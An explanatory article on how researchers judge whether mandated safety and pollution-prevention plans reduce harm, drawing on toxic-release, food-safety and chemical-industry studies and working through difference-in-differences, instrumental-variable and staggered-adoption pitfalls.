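# Measuring whether mandated safety and environmental plans prevent rare harms

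## What is a planning mandate, and what would show that it works?

A planning mandate is a law that requires firms to assess a risk they create and write their own plan for reducing it. Many of these laws also require firms to follow the plan. The law leaves the choice of equipment and methods to the firm and sets no limit on accidents or emissions. Governments use such laws for food processing, chemical plants, pipelines, offshore drilling and toxic pollution, and some now require safety plans from the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. Much of the academic literature uses the term management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gave that name to a family of rules that earlier writers had called enforced self-regulation or systems-based standards.

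Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. To control sulphur from a power station, a technology-based rule would require a specific action, such as installing a scrubber. A performance-based rule would limit the sulphur that leaves the chimney, and the operator could meet the limit with cleaner coal, a scrubber or a more efficient plant. A planning mandate would require the operator to work out where its sulphur comes from, decide what to do about it and write the decision down. Many mandates would also require the operator to act on the decision and keep records of doing so.

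Real mandates differ in what they require of a firm once it has written its plan. A 1996 rule from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) requires meat and poultry plants to run a hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) system. Each plant charts its production line, finds the points where it can stop contamination, sets its own limit for each point, and logs its checks and corrections. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a similar rule for hazardous chemical processes in 1992. Both rules require firms to carry out their plans. Under the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act, a plant must analyse its use of toxic chemicals and have a state-authorised planner certify its plan for using less, but it does not have to carry out the plan.

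Coglianese and Lazer built a small model of when it is useful to require firms to plan. Planning costs a firm some amount C, and beforehand the firm can only guess at the payoff M from carrying out the plan. A firm that expects M to be less than C won't plan, even if planning would have revealed savings. If the law makes it plan and M turns out to be positive, the firm will carry out the plan without further pressure. If M turns out to be negative, because the plan helps the public but costs the firm money, the government must also enforce the plan.

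Enforcement also affects whether a firm wants to plan in the first place. In their example, a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a saving of $1 million, so planning has an expected value of $100,000. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that planning will uncover a measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million on it, the expected value drops to minus $100,000 and the firm would prefer not to plan. If the law requires a plan anyway, the firm has a reason to write one that identifies nothing expensive.

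*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board Special Report 324, 2018) offers a finer classification. The Board is part of the US National Academies. A committee of 14 specialists wrote the report, and the federal pipeline regulator was the main sponsor. The second chapter, *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, sorts rules by whether they command an action (means) or a result (ends), and by whether they target one contributor to a problem (micro) or the problem as a whole (macro).

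| | Means: the firm must do something | Ends: the firm must achieve or avoid something |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro:** one contributor to the risk | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a limit |
| **Macro:** the risk as a whole | Analyse threats, run a safety management programme, revise the plan at regular intervals | Keep the workplace free of recognised hazards |

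Planning mandates belong in the macro-means cell. Regulators often call them "performance-based" because they give firms freedom, but the committee thought this label misleading because such rules rarely require any particular level of performance. A refinery can follow an excellent plan and still explode without having broken the mandate, while one that has never had a fire breaks it by failing to write a plan. Evidence that firms comply is therefore not enough to show that safety has improved.

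### From the law to the harm

A planning mandate reduces harm only if the law leads to a written plan, the plan changes what people at the plant do, the new practice lowers the hazard, and the lower hazard leads to fewer injuries, illnesses or spills. A study may measure any of these steps, so two studies that both conclude that a mandate works may have measured different ones.

Food safety illustrates this well, because Coglianese and Lazer collected figures for nearly every link:

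- **Plans.** The USDA reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, slightly under 1 per cent of those it inspects. It found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of these the hazard analysis was incomplete.
- **Practice.** The Food and Drug Administration saw better sanitation among seafood processors after its own version of the rule took effect.
- **Hazard.** USDA inspectors found Salmonella less often in meat than before, by roughly 10 to 60 per cent depending on the product.
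- **Harm.** The combined incidence of illness from seven foodborne bacteria fell by 23 per cent between 1996 and 2001.

The programme looks like a failure from the first figure alone but a success from the last. The figures also don't give a clear causal account, because contamination went down even though nearly all of the reviewed plants fell short. Flawed plans may still have helped, but the USDA's 1996 rule also set performance standards for Salmonella, which are micro-ends requirements in the committee's terms, and those could have caused much of the reduction without the plans. Coglianese and Lazer themselves warn that these are before-and-after figures with no control for other causes.

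A planning mandate can also fail in ways that a count of plans would miss. The Transportation Research Board committee cites research on risk management plans for hazardous chemicals in which some smaller firms moved chemicals off site to stay under the threshold for regulation. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule raised the risk it was meant to reduce. Offshore oil workers use the term "pencil-whipping" for thoroughly documenting a management system that has little to do with practice. Results from Massachusetts are more encouraging. About 80 per cent of surveyed facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects their planning had identified, though the law did not require them to. However, the survey could not show which projects the firms would have undertaken anyway.

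### Identification, measurement and precision

Suppose a study does reach the last link and finds fewer harms. It can still go wrong in three separate ways.

Identification is the reasoning, including its assumptions, that justifies attributing a pattern in data to the law. It requires choosing what to compare the outcome with. Massachusetts credited its toxics law, at least in part, with an 87 per cent fall in toxic emissions, which was better than the national average. But Coglianese and Lazer point out that many New England states without a comparable programme also beat that average. Damage claims in the chemical industry fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1997. The Transportation Research Board committee later described this as a decline over roughly the ten years after OSHA's rule, but OSHA adopted the rule in 1992, so about half of the period came before it.

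Measurement depends on whether the record matches what happened. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, federal inspectors visited a fish processor about once a year and relied on the firm's own log between visits. A firm that expects to be penalized for lapses has little reason to log them. A mandate can also teach staff to notice and report leaks they used to ignore, so that recorded leaks go up while actual leaks go down.

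Precision depends on having enough events to tell a real change from luck. An industry with two explosions in the past twenty years could easily have none in the next ten, with or without a new law.

Fixing one of these problems usually doesn't fix the others. Data from more plants makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct a bad comparison. A very good comparison group doesn't help if the law has changed how covered firms keep their records, and three accidents are too few for a precise estimate even if the records are accurate.

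### The counterfactual and how researchers estimate it

The ideal comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same firms over the same years without the law. Nobody can observe that, but researchers often estimate it with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change among firms the law doesn't cover from the change among firms it does.

Say that several states adopt a planning law and that average toxic releases per plant there fall from 100 units to 70. In states without the law, releases fall from 100 to 85 over the same years. A before-and-after study of the adopters alone would credit the law with a fall of 30. Difference-in-differences gives

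$$(70 - 100) - (85 - 100) = -30 + 15 = -15$$

The estimate is a fall of 15 units, provided that plants in the adopting states would also have gone from 100 to 85 if their states had passed no law. This proviso is the parallel trends assumption. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) gives a formal definition for two groups and two periods, which amounts to

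$$E[Y^{0}_{\text{after}} - Y^{0}_{\text{before}} \mid \text{adopters}] = E[Y^{0}_{\text{after}} - Y^{0}_{\text{before}} \mid \text{non-adopters}]$$

where Y⁰ is the outcome a plant would have without the law and E is an average. For the adopters, the "after" term on the left is the counterfactual, so no amount of data can confirm the equation directly. If the adopting states had been on course for 75 anyway, the law achieved a fall of 5. If they had been on course for 70, it achieved nothing. The observed numbers would be the same in every case.

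A lasting difference between the two groups, such as older plants in one group, cancels out as long as it doesn't also make releases change at a different pace. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental* (2025) states more generally that parallel trends can hold even when unobserved factors separate the groups. Researchers can also weaken the assumption by requiring parallel trends only among similar units, for example by comparing paper mills with other paper mills. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) writes this version as the same equation, conditional on characteristics fixed before the law.

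Both groups in the example start at 100, which hides the fact that the estimate can depend on whether changes are measured in units or percentages. If the non-adopters had instead started at 200 and fallen to 170, both groups would have fallen by 30 units, and the estimated effect would be zero. But the non-adopters would have fallen by only 15 per cent. Applying that percentage to the adopters gives an expected fall from 100 to 85 without the law, so the estimated effect would again be a fall of 15. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental* treats this dependence on scale as a reason why parallel trends is rarely uncontroversial, since trends that are parallel on one scale typically are not on another. A researcher therefore has to explain why plants would have changed by equal amounts or by equal percentages, because the choice can determine whether the law appears to work.

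*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) includes two assumptions besides parallel trends. Firms must not change their behaviour before the law starts (no anticipation), and the law must not affect firms in the comparison group (no spillover). Planning mandates may violate the second assumption, because a company that writes a plan for its plant in an adopting state may well use the same ideas at its plant in a state without the law. Releases then fall in both places, and the estimate understates the law's effect. Even when every assumption holds, the method estimates the average effect on the places that adopted the law, which may differ from the effect it would have on those that declined to.

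### Judging rules against catastrophes

Toxic releases happen every day, but the blowouts, explosions and pipeline ruptures that concerned the Transportation Research Board committee are rare. The committee held that changes in the risk of such events seldom show up in incident data. A long period without one can persuade a regulator that its rules are controlling the risk when they aren't. A single disaster can persuade people that the rules are failing, which may also be false, and lead to demands for an overhaul.

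Before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers, many observers presumed that US offshore rules were working well. Weeks before the explosion, President Obama had said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. About six months after it, the Interior Department finalised a planning mandate for offshore operators. The committee thought the weakness of the older, highly specific rules had been visible in principle before 2010, though not yet in the incident data.

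Planning mandates would be hard to evaluate even if the harms were not rare, because most firms already had some kind of management system and the law's benefit is only what it added. A multinational driller based in Britain, where similar rules had applied for years, might change very little when the American rule took effect.

The committee found hardly any evidence about outcomes. Norway's offshore regulator estimated, using an index built partly from lesser incidents, that the likelihood of a major accident had halved in a decade, but there were too few major accidents to check the estimate. The only study the committee knew of that could support a causal claim was Lori Bennear's 2007 comparison of toxic releases in states with and without planning laws. The committee did not try to judge effectiveness, which was outside its assignment.

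Regulators still have to choose a design, and the committee advised them to choose one that fits the problem and the firms. A specific rule is enough where a source of risk is well understood and common to most firms, which is why US pipeline operators must take part in "call before you dig" systems. The danger from excavators also varies with what lies along the route, so the regulator adds a planning mandate under which each operator designs its own damage prevention programme. Large pipeline companies tend to like this freedom, while small gas utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to write such programmes and preferred plain instructions.

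The last requirement, and possibly the hardest to meet, is the regulator's own capacity. British and Norwegian authorities oversee fewer than 500 offshore facilities and have relatively large expert staffs, who scrutinise a company's plan before operations begin. The American offshore regulator had about 125 inspectors for more than 2,000 facilities. For local gas networks, the US pipeline regulator relies on state inspectors and gives them an 11-page form of about 50 mostly yes-or-no questions. Its own auditors of interstate gas pipelines use a 132-page manual.

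A regulator can check all of this without waiting for an accident. A poor fit is a fair reason to expect a poor result, but a good fit is much weaker evidence of success, because it makes the early steps in the chain more likely to work without showing that the risk of catastrophe has fallen. The committee acknowledged that a reduction might never be provable, and raised the possibility that orderly planning has no effect, or even does harm, if the main causes of catastrophe are chaotic.

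Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for planning mandates where government cannot cheaply measure the outcome and where firms differ too much for one required technology to suit them all. The same conditions make the mandates hard to evaluate, because an evaluator lacks a good outcome measure and will struggle to find comparable firms. Pollution is a partial exception because US plants have to report their toxic releases to a public register, and statistical work on planning mandates has progressed furthest there.

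## Would the places that adopted planning laws have improved anyway?

During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted planning mandates for factories that use toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, just over 31,000 in all. Her data came from the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register that relies on plants' own estimates. She looked at the total weight of chemicals released, the plants' pollution prevention work and the number of chemicals they reported. Plants under a mandate cut the weight of their releases more than other plants did, and were more likely to take up source reduction, which means creating less waste instead of treating it afterwards.

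Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on the Harvard project behind the study, wrote that plants under a mandate cut releases "by 30% more" than other plants. The phrase is ambiguous. If other plants cut their releases by 20 per cent, those under a mandate might have cut theirs by 26 per cent (a cut 30 per cent bigger), by 44 per cent (releases 30 per cent below the level they would otherwise have reached) or by 50 per cent (30 percentage points more). Even the smallest of these effects would be notable for a law that doesn't require plants to cut releases.

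Bennear controlled for residents' environmental preferences, other regulations, the characteristics of plants and firms, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. These controls account only for differences she could measure. In a 2004 progress report, Stavins and Miller called the 14 adoptions a "natural policy experiment", but the states chose to adopt the laws instead of being assigned them at random. If their plants were already going to make bigger cuts than plants elsewhere, part of the 30 per cent reduction would have happened without the laws.

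Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect. They followed 6,486 plants that reported to the TRI every year from 1988 to 2003, and estimated that state pollution prevention programmes cut a plant's annual releases by 11 to 15 per cent. These programmes are a broader group than planning mandates. Bui and Kapon counted technical assistance, educational outreach, grants, awards, filing fees, and penalties for failing to report, none of which requires a plant to write a plan, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts Bennear's. *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, which covers plants of S&P 500 firms from 1991 to 2001, does examine mandatory planning. Plants in states that required planning and reporting adopted more pollution prevention measures, even where state law put little emphasis on toxic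 waste. This is some evidence that mandates change what plants do, an early step towards reducing harm, but the study attributes the fall in releases to toxic waste legislation more generally.

### Why states pass environmental laws

Bui and Kapon treat the dates on which states adopted their programmes as exogenous, meaning unrelated to anything else that was changing plants' releases at the time. Besley and Case (2000), in *Unnatural Experiments?*, argue that researchers should be wary of this assumption because the economic and political conditions that lead legislators to act may also affect the outcome, a problem called policy endogeneity. For example, a state may pass a toxics law because its residents have turned against a polluting industry, and those residents may already be pressing local plants to clean up. Besley and Case, who studied benefits for injured workers, conclude that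 researchers have to identify and control for whatever led to the policy change.

The problem can be large. *Can Policy Changes Be Treated as Natural Experiments?* re-estimates how cigarette and beer sales respond to state taxes, using only the tax changes that result from the timing of state elections. For both products, the new estimates differ considerably from the conventional ones.

Environmental laws also follow patterns. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, Alberini and Austin (1997) used states' industry, existing environmental programmes, wealth, education and politics to explain when they adopted strict liability for hazardous waste. If these factors help predict when a state adopts a law, the timing isn't random. Kraft, Abel and Stephan studied 11,353 plants for a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop (proceedings published as *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the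 Effectiveness of Government Interventions*, 2004). The share of a state's residents who belonged to conservation groups best predicted how many plants cut their releases for each plant that increased them. Strong conservation groups presumably also make a toxics law more likely. Kraft and his colleagues found that older studies were divided on whether severe pollution itself leads states to act.

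Most legislatures could not have been reacting to TRI data, as Bui and Kapon point out. The government first published reliable TRI figures, for 1988, in October 1990, when 27 states already had a programme. By the time the next year's figures came out in May 1991, 48 states had one. Legislatures could still have been reacting to pollution they knew about from other sources, or to a change in public mood. A single plant is usually too small to sway state policy, as an earlier draft, Bui (2011), *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, notes, but public mood can affect every plant in a state at once.

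The adoption dates also make the effect hard to estimate. Only one state adopted a programme after 1992, so there were soon almost no states yet to adopt that could serve as a comparison, and the result depends on differences of a few years in when states adopted. Comparing early with late adopters can also introduce bias, as the next section explains. Bui and Kapon found a large effect in states that adopted before 1990 and no statistically significant effect in states that adopted after 1990. But their data start in 1988, so the only early adopters with any data from before adoption are the states that adopted in 1989, and they have just one year of it. The early adopters therefore have 1,692 plant-years of data from before adoption and 57,409 from after.

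As a check, Bui and Kapon moved every adoption date one year earlier and estimated the "effect" of the false date. It was close to zero, which they took as evidence against a spurious result. Two problems weaken this check. Moving the dates leaves the 1989 adopters with no earlier year for comparison, so the states behind the large early effect drop out. And if the effect lasts, an estimate using the false date should still capture most of it, because nearly all the years after the false date also come after the real one. The near-zero estimate therefore suggests that the main result depends heavily on a few observations around the time of adoption.

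### Which way the bias runs

When greener states adopt a law, it can look better or worse than it is, depending on whether their plants would have cut releases faster or slower than plants elsewhere without it. The finding about conservation groups suggests their plants were already cutting faster, which would make the law look better. But greener states may also have made the cheap cuts before the law arrived, which would leave less to cut afterwards and make the law look worse. In Bui and Kapon's data, the average plant in an early-adopting state released only 78 per cent as much as one in a late-adopting state. Among plants subject to a stricter federal rule for pulp and paper mills, those in states with less political support for strict regulation had higher releases from 1996 to 2005, but also larger declines.

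A state that reacts to a bad year produces a more predictable bias. Releases go up and down for reasons such as orders, breakdowns and maintenance, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This is regression to the mean. If μ is a state's normal level and ρ is the share of an unusual deviation that carries over to the next year, then without any law

$$E[Y_{\text{next}} \mid Y_{\text{now}}] = \mu + \rho\,(Y_{\text{now}} - \mu)$$

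Suppose a state's releases jump from a normal level of 100 to 130, and an alarmed legislature passes a planning mandate. If 40% of a deviation from normal carries over to the next year (ρ = 0.4), the expected level next year is 112 even if every plant ignores the law. If releases in other states stay at 100, the difference-in-differences estimate of the law's effect is a fall of 18. Averaging over more years before the law reduces this error because the bad year counts for less.

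States also tend to pass several laws together. The 14 states in Bennear's study required plants to file public progress reports as well as to plan, and four also required yearly disclosure of how much of each chemical a plant used. Her estimate measures the combined effect of these requirements. If a state hired more inspectors in the same year, the estimate might include their effect too. Other measures that reduce releases make the mandate look more effective than it is, while a simultaneous budget cut at the state's environmental agency would make it look less effective.

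Federal rules can cause the same confusion when they affect some states' industries more than others. The Clean Air Act covers about half of TRI releases by weight. EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme asked companies to halve their releases of 17 chemicals by 1995. They met the target a year early, but Bui and Kapon point out that the Clean Air Act also regulated all 17. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) examined whether those cuts would have happened anyway and give the programme little credit for them. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries, concludes that people had overrated the TRI and underrated conventional rules on other pollutants.

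Bui and Kapon repeated their analysis without the chemicals that the Clean Air Act regulates. The estimated fall grew from about 11 to nearly 18 per cent, so the Act can't easily explain their result. But this doesn't separate the effects of the different state measures. For the remaining chemicals, technical assistance was associated with a fall of about 20 per cent. If a state with a planning law also sent engineers to advise its plants, their advice could account for much of the state's progress.

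A state that is considering a planning mandate because it worked elsewhere may also expect too much from it. Rasmusen (1998), in *Observed Choice and Optimism in Estimating the Effects of Government Policies*, observes that governments use a policy more where it costs them less, so an analyst who treats all places as alike will overestimate its net benefit. A state with an experienced environmental agency may have adopted a planning law because it could run one cheaply, and a state without such an agency shouldn't expect the same net benefit.

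### Fourteen states and 31,000 plants

Chance can still matter with 31,000 plants, because the law varies by state and so do many other things that affect releases, such as a recession in the main local industry or a new governor's approach to enforcement. These affect thousands of plants together, so doubling the number of plants in the register without adding states would not double the number of independent tests of the law.

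A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Let each state have its own random change in releases, with standard deviation σ_s, and let each plant have a further random change of its own, with standard deviation σ_p. If states count equally, with similar numbers of plants in each, the standard error of the difference between 14 adopting states and 36 others is roughly

$$\sqrt{\sigma_s^2\left(\frac{1}{14}+\frac{1}{36}\right)+\sigma_p^2\left(\frac{1}{N_1}+\frac{1}{N_0}\right)}$$

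where N₁ and N₀ are the numbers of plants in each group. Take 9,000 plants in adopting states and 22,000 elsewhere, a σ_s of 20 percentage points and a σ_p of 200. The plant term alone gives a standard error of 2.5 points. With the state term included it is 6.8 points, and no number of extra plants could bring it below 6.3. On these invented figures, a true difference of 30 points would stand out clearly, but one of 10 points could easily be luck. An analyst who treated the plants as independent would be confident about both.

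Comparisons of fewer states give stranger results. Eleven states in Bui and Kapon's data had set state-wide targets for reducing toxic waste or releases. Between adoption and the target date, estimated releases fell by about 39 per cent in the three early adopters and rose by about 75 per cent in the three late adopters. Bui and Kapon suspected that these results were partly due to the small number of plants in so few states, and to the Clean Air Act. It is more likely that something else happened in one or two of the states than that similar programmes had such opposite effects.

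To test whether chance could explain the gap, researchers can pick 14 states at random, treat them as if they had adopted the law, and repeat the analysis thousands of times with a new random set each time. If random sets rarely produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is a poor explanation for it. This test doesn't address policy endogeneity, because states chose whether to adopt the law, and the reasons for their choice may also have affected the outcome.

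### When firms choose for themselves

Selection is harder to correct for when each firm decides whether to take part. Responsible Care, a programme that the US chemical industry's trade association launched in 1988, requires members to follow codes of practice on safety and pollution. It relies on the same idea as planning mandates, that better management prevents harm, but firms can avoid it by not joining the association.

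Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, explain how the choice to join the programme could bias a comparison in either direction. Firms that already take safety seriously can join easily, which would make the programme look more effective than it is. Firms with poor reputations might join to deflect criticism, knowing that the association has never expelled a member for breaking the rules, and that would make it look less effective. Member plants in the study had more accidents than other plants, at 0.81 against 0.64 per 100 plants a year, but they also tended to be bigger, so the raw comparison is weak evidence of the programme's effect.

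Li and colleagues studied 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, in what they regard as the first rigorous test of self-regulation's effect on accidents. Their main estimate was that membership in Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation programme, cut accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3 per cent. The estimate relied on an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a firm joins but has no other connection with its accidents. They used the pressure that firms faced from pollution regulators, reasoning that it would push a firm to join without otherwise affecting accidents at its plants.

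In the simplest case, with firms under either high or low pressure, the method divides one difference by another:

$$\text{effect of joining} = \frac{\text{accidents}_{\text{high}} - \text{accidents}_{\text{low}}}{\text{share joining}_{\text{high}} - \text{share joining}_{\text{low}}}$$

Suppose that 60 per cent of firms under high pressure join, compared with 40 per cent of firms under low pressure, and that the high-pressure group has 3.6 accidents per 100 plants a year while the low-pressure group has 4.0. If pressure affects accidents only by making firms join, the extra 20 per cent of firms that join must account for the whole gap of 0.4. The estimated effect of joining is then −0.4 / 0.2, or 2 fewer accidents per 100 plants. Now suppose that pollution inspectors also make managers in the high-pressure group repair leaking valves, and that this prevents 0.2 accidents per 100 plants whether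 or not the firm joins. Joining then accounts for only 0.2 of the gap, so its true effect is 1 fewer accident per 100 plants. The error in the estimate is five times the direct effect of the repairs because pressure led only an extra fifth of firms to join.

Researchers can use the data to test whether an instrument affects which firms join, but not whether it affects accidents other than through joining. Even a valid instrument normally gives the effect only for firms whose decision depended on it, which excludes firms that would have joined anyway.

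The 69.3 per cent figure is uncertain. In the same study, matching, which compares members with non-members that looked equally likely to join, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If firms whose safety was worse than the data show were more likely to join, matching would understate the benefit and the instrumental estimate could be right. If regulatory pressure also improved safety directly, the instrumental estimate would be too high. For accidents involving process safety or breaches of the programme's codes, the instrumental estimate was a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants, nearly twice the reduction for all accidents. A subset can't fall by more than the total unless other accidents rose, so these estimates probably depend a lot on the statistical model.

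Li and colleagues studied a later rule, introduced in 2005, that required the association's members to have an independent auditor certify their management systems. Using data on 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, they compared the change in accidents at member plants with the change at other chemical plants. They estimated an increase of 0.09 accidents per 100 plants a year, with a standard error of 0.27, and correcting for self-selection didn't alter the conclusion. The sample contained only 150 accidents, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.44 fewer accidents to 0.62 more, so the study might not have detected an effect even if certification had halved members' accidents.

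The two results are compatible. One concerns joining Responsible Care, and the other concerns adding an outside audit for firms that had mostly joined years before, so joining could have made plants much safer even if the audit added nothing. Another of Li and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the earlier one. They re-estimated the effect of membership for 1995 to 2010, using a similar model, and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the benefit was limited to the early years and early members, or that other firms caught up. The instruments may also have weakened, since in their data neither air pollution inspections nor a county's failure to meet air quality standards significantly predicted which firms were members.

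Bui and Kapon also used an instrument to test whether adoption dates were endogenous. They chose the ratio of a state's debt to its revenue, which they assumed affects whether the state adopts a programme but not how much its plants release. They compared estimates with and without the instrument and found no sign that the dates were endogenous. But a state's revenue falls when its factories are doing badly, and factories that produce less usually release less. If the debt ratio is connected to releases in this way, the test result is weak evidence that the dates were exogenous.

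### What the remedies still assume

The most common check on difference-in-differences is whether outcomes for adopters and non-adopters moved in parallel before the law. A gap that was already widening is a clear warning, and a sudden spike just before adoption suggests regression to the mean. Parallel trends are reassuring only if whatever kept them parallel continued after the law, and a new governor or a second law could change that. The check also requires several years of earlier data. The TRI's first usable year is 1988, so a state that adopted a mandate in 1990 has only two years to show a trend.

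Matching plants by industry, size and past releases removes differences in those traits, but it assumes that no unmeasured difference affects later changes in releases. A paper mill in an environmentally minded state still has different neighbours and inspectors from the mill it is matched with elsewhere. Matching on a single year's releases can also bias the comparison through regression to the mean. If plants in the comparison states normally release less, those that match a high-releasing plant in an adopting state will often be ones whose releases were unusually high that year. Their releases will fall the next year anyway, which makes the law look less effective than it is.

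Comparing plants on either side of a state border accounts better for local conditions, since the plants may share customers, workers and weather. It assumes that nothing else changed at the border when the law did. But state inspections and budgets can also change on only one side, so the comparison can't separate the effects of laws adopted at the same time. It is also biased if a company moves its dirtiest work across the border, or if plants there adopt ideas from the mandated plans, although Bui and Kapon found that ideas spread more within industries than between neighbouring states. There are usually few plants near any one border, and the number of states remains small.

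Researchers can also put bounds on the effect by stating how far from parallel the trends might have been and reporting the range of effects that this allows. In the earlier example, difference-in-differences gave a fall of 15 units. If adopters would have improved by up to 10 units more than the others without any law, the true effect is a fall of between 5 and 15. If the trends could have differed by 20 units in either direction, the effect lies anywhere between a fall of 35 and a rise of 5. The choice of limit is a judgement. Researchers often base it on how much the trends differed before the law, which assumes that they would not have differed much more afterwards if the law had not passed.

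Bennear's result is harder to explain without the planning laws than Bui and Kapon's. If the laws had no effect, plants in the 14 states would have had to be heading for cuts some 30 per cent larger than elsewhere anyway, even after her controls for public attitudes and other regulation. Bui and Kapon's difference of 11 to 15 per cent is much easier to attribute to politics, timing or a few unusual states. The planning mandates, together with the public reporting they required, probably reduced the releases that plants reported, but the size of the reduction is far less certain.

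## When does a planning law start to have its effect?

Every difference-in-differences estimate depends on the date the researcher chooses as the start of the law. For a planning mandate, this could be when a legislator proposes it, when the legislature enacts it, when plants must finish their plans, when they file their first progress report, or when an inspector first penalises a plant for a missing or worthless plan. Years can pass between the first of these dates and the last, and plants may cut their releases at any point in between.

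The choice of start date can determine what gets credit for an improvement. EPA launched its voluntary 33/50 programme in 1991 but measured progress from 1988. In an undergraduate thesis, *A Comparison of Pollution Prevention (P2) Programs across the U.S*, Petersen (2016) says that many of the large polluters that joined had cut their releases before the programme existed and could count part of those cuts towards its goal.

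Suppose that average releases stay at 100 in states without a planning law and fall in an adopting state as follows. The last column gives the difference-in-differences estimate if the researcher counts that year as the first year of the law.

| Year | Event | Releases | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 100 | |
| 2 | Proposal | 96 | −16 |
| 3 | Enactment | 92 | −17 |
| 4 | Plan deadline | 84 | −18.7 |
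| 5 | First progress reports | 76 | −19 |
| 6 | First enforcement | 72 | −17.6 |

By year 6 the law has cut releases by 28, but no starting date gives an estimate above 19. If enactment is taken as the start, releases average 81 from year 3 to year 6, which is 19 less than they would have been without the law. The estimate is only 17 because some plants acted on the proposal, and this anticipation lowered the "before" average to 98. The remaining gap, between 19 and 28, comes from phase-in, because the "after" average includes years when plants had not yet carried out most of their plans.

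Anticipation can also make a law look more effective than it is. A plant that expects to report its progress to the public may delay easy cuts in its releases until they count toward that progress, which makes releases before the law unusually high.

Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, consider it plausible to assume that a treatment has no effect before it begins if people don't know it is coming. The assumption can fail when they do know. They cite a study in which expected changes to liability law affected the supply of doctors before the changes took effect. Plants often know that a planning law is coming because state legislatures debate these laws in public. Firms may also write plans without a law, as some AI developers did.

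*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* makes the problem precise by letting each year's outcome depend on a place's whole history of adoption, including the years still to come. That paper (2025) writes the outcome in year k, had the policy never started during the study, as

$$Y_k^{\bar{a}_\tau=\bar{0}_\tau}$$

where the string of zeros covers every year up to the last, τ. What a researcher observes in year 2 of the table is the outcome for a state that will adopt in year 3. The two are equal only if the coming law has not yet changed anything.

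When people may have reacted to a law before it took effect, researchers usually set its start in the analysis to a date before anyone could have reacted. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess (2021), in *Revisiting Event Study Designs*, point out that the same method works with these earlier event dates. The change leaves fewer "before" years, and researchers still have to assume that no one reacted before some date, because otherwise no year could serve as a baseline.

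When a law is phased in, researchers can estimate its effect separately for each stage. Bui and Kapon did this for states that had set targets for reducing toxic waste or releases. In the three early-adopting states, releases of chemicals not covered by the Clean Air Act were about 56 per cent below their pre-adoption level in the years between adoption and the target date. After the target date they were about 23 per cent below it, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change. A researcher who had dated the programmes from the target date would probably have found a rise in releases instead of a fall, though three states are too few to show much about the effect of targets.

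### Early adopters as controls

When states adopt a law in different years, most studies have used one regression for all of them:

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta_t + \tau D_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here α captures permanent differences between plants or states, β captures what they all share in a given year, and D switches from 0 to 1 when the law is adopted. The coefficient τ is meant to measure the law's effect. It equals the ordinary difference-in-differences estimate when there is a single adoption date, but it can be badly wrong when adoption is staggered, even if trends are parallel and nobody anticipates the law.

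In a two-state example, state E adopts a law in year 1 and state L adopts one in year 2. Releases in both states would have stayed flat without the laws, so the changes a researcher observes equal the laws' true effects.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State E | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| State L | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Between years 0 and 1 only E adopts, so L is a sound control:

$$(-1-0)-(0-0)=-1$$

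Between years 1 and 2 only L adopts, so the regression uses E as the control:

$$(-1-0)-(-3-(-1))=-1+2=+1$$

The regression gives the two comparisons equal weight and produces an estimated effect of zero, although the laws reduced releases in every year they were in force. The second comparison is biased because E's releases were still falling as a result of E's own law. That comparison uses E's fall of 2 as the estimate of how much L's releases would have fallen without a law. L's releases fell by only 1, so L's law appears to have increased them by 1.

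Borusyak and colleagues call these "forbidden comparisons". For two states and three years, they show that the coefficient always equals

$$\tau = \tau_{E1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{L2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\tau_{E2}$$

Because of the minus sign, a larger reduction in E's releases in year 2 makes the law look less effective in the regression. If E's law had cut releases by 5 that year instead of 3, the estimate would have been +1, and the law would have appeared to increase pollution.

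Adding a third state that never adopts helps only partly. If its releases also stay flat, the regression estimate is −1, while the average of the three true effects is −1.67. The two differ because E's fall of 3 in year 2 now gets no weight.

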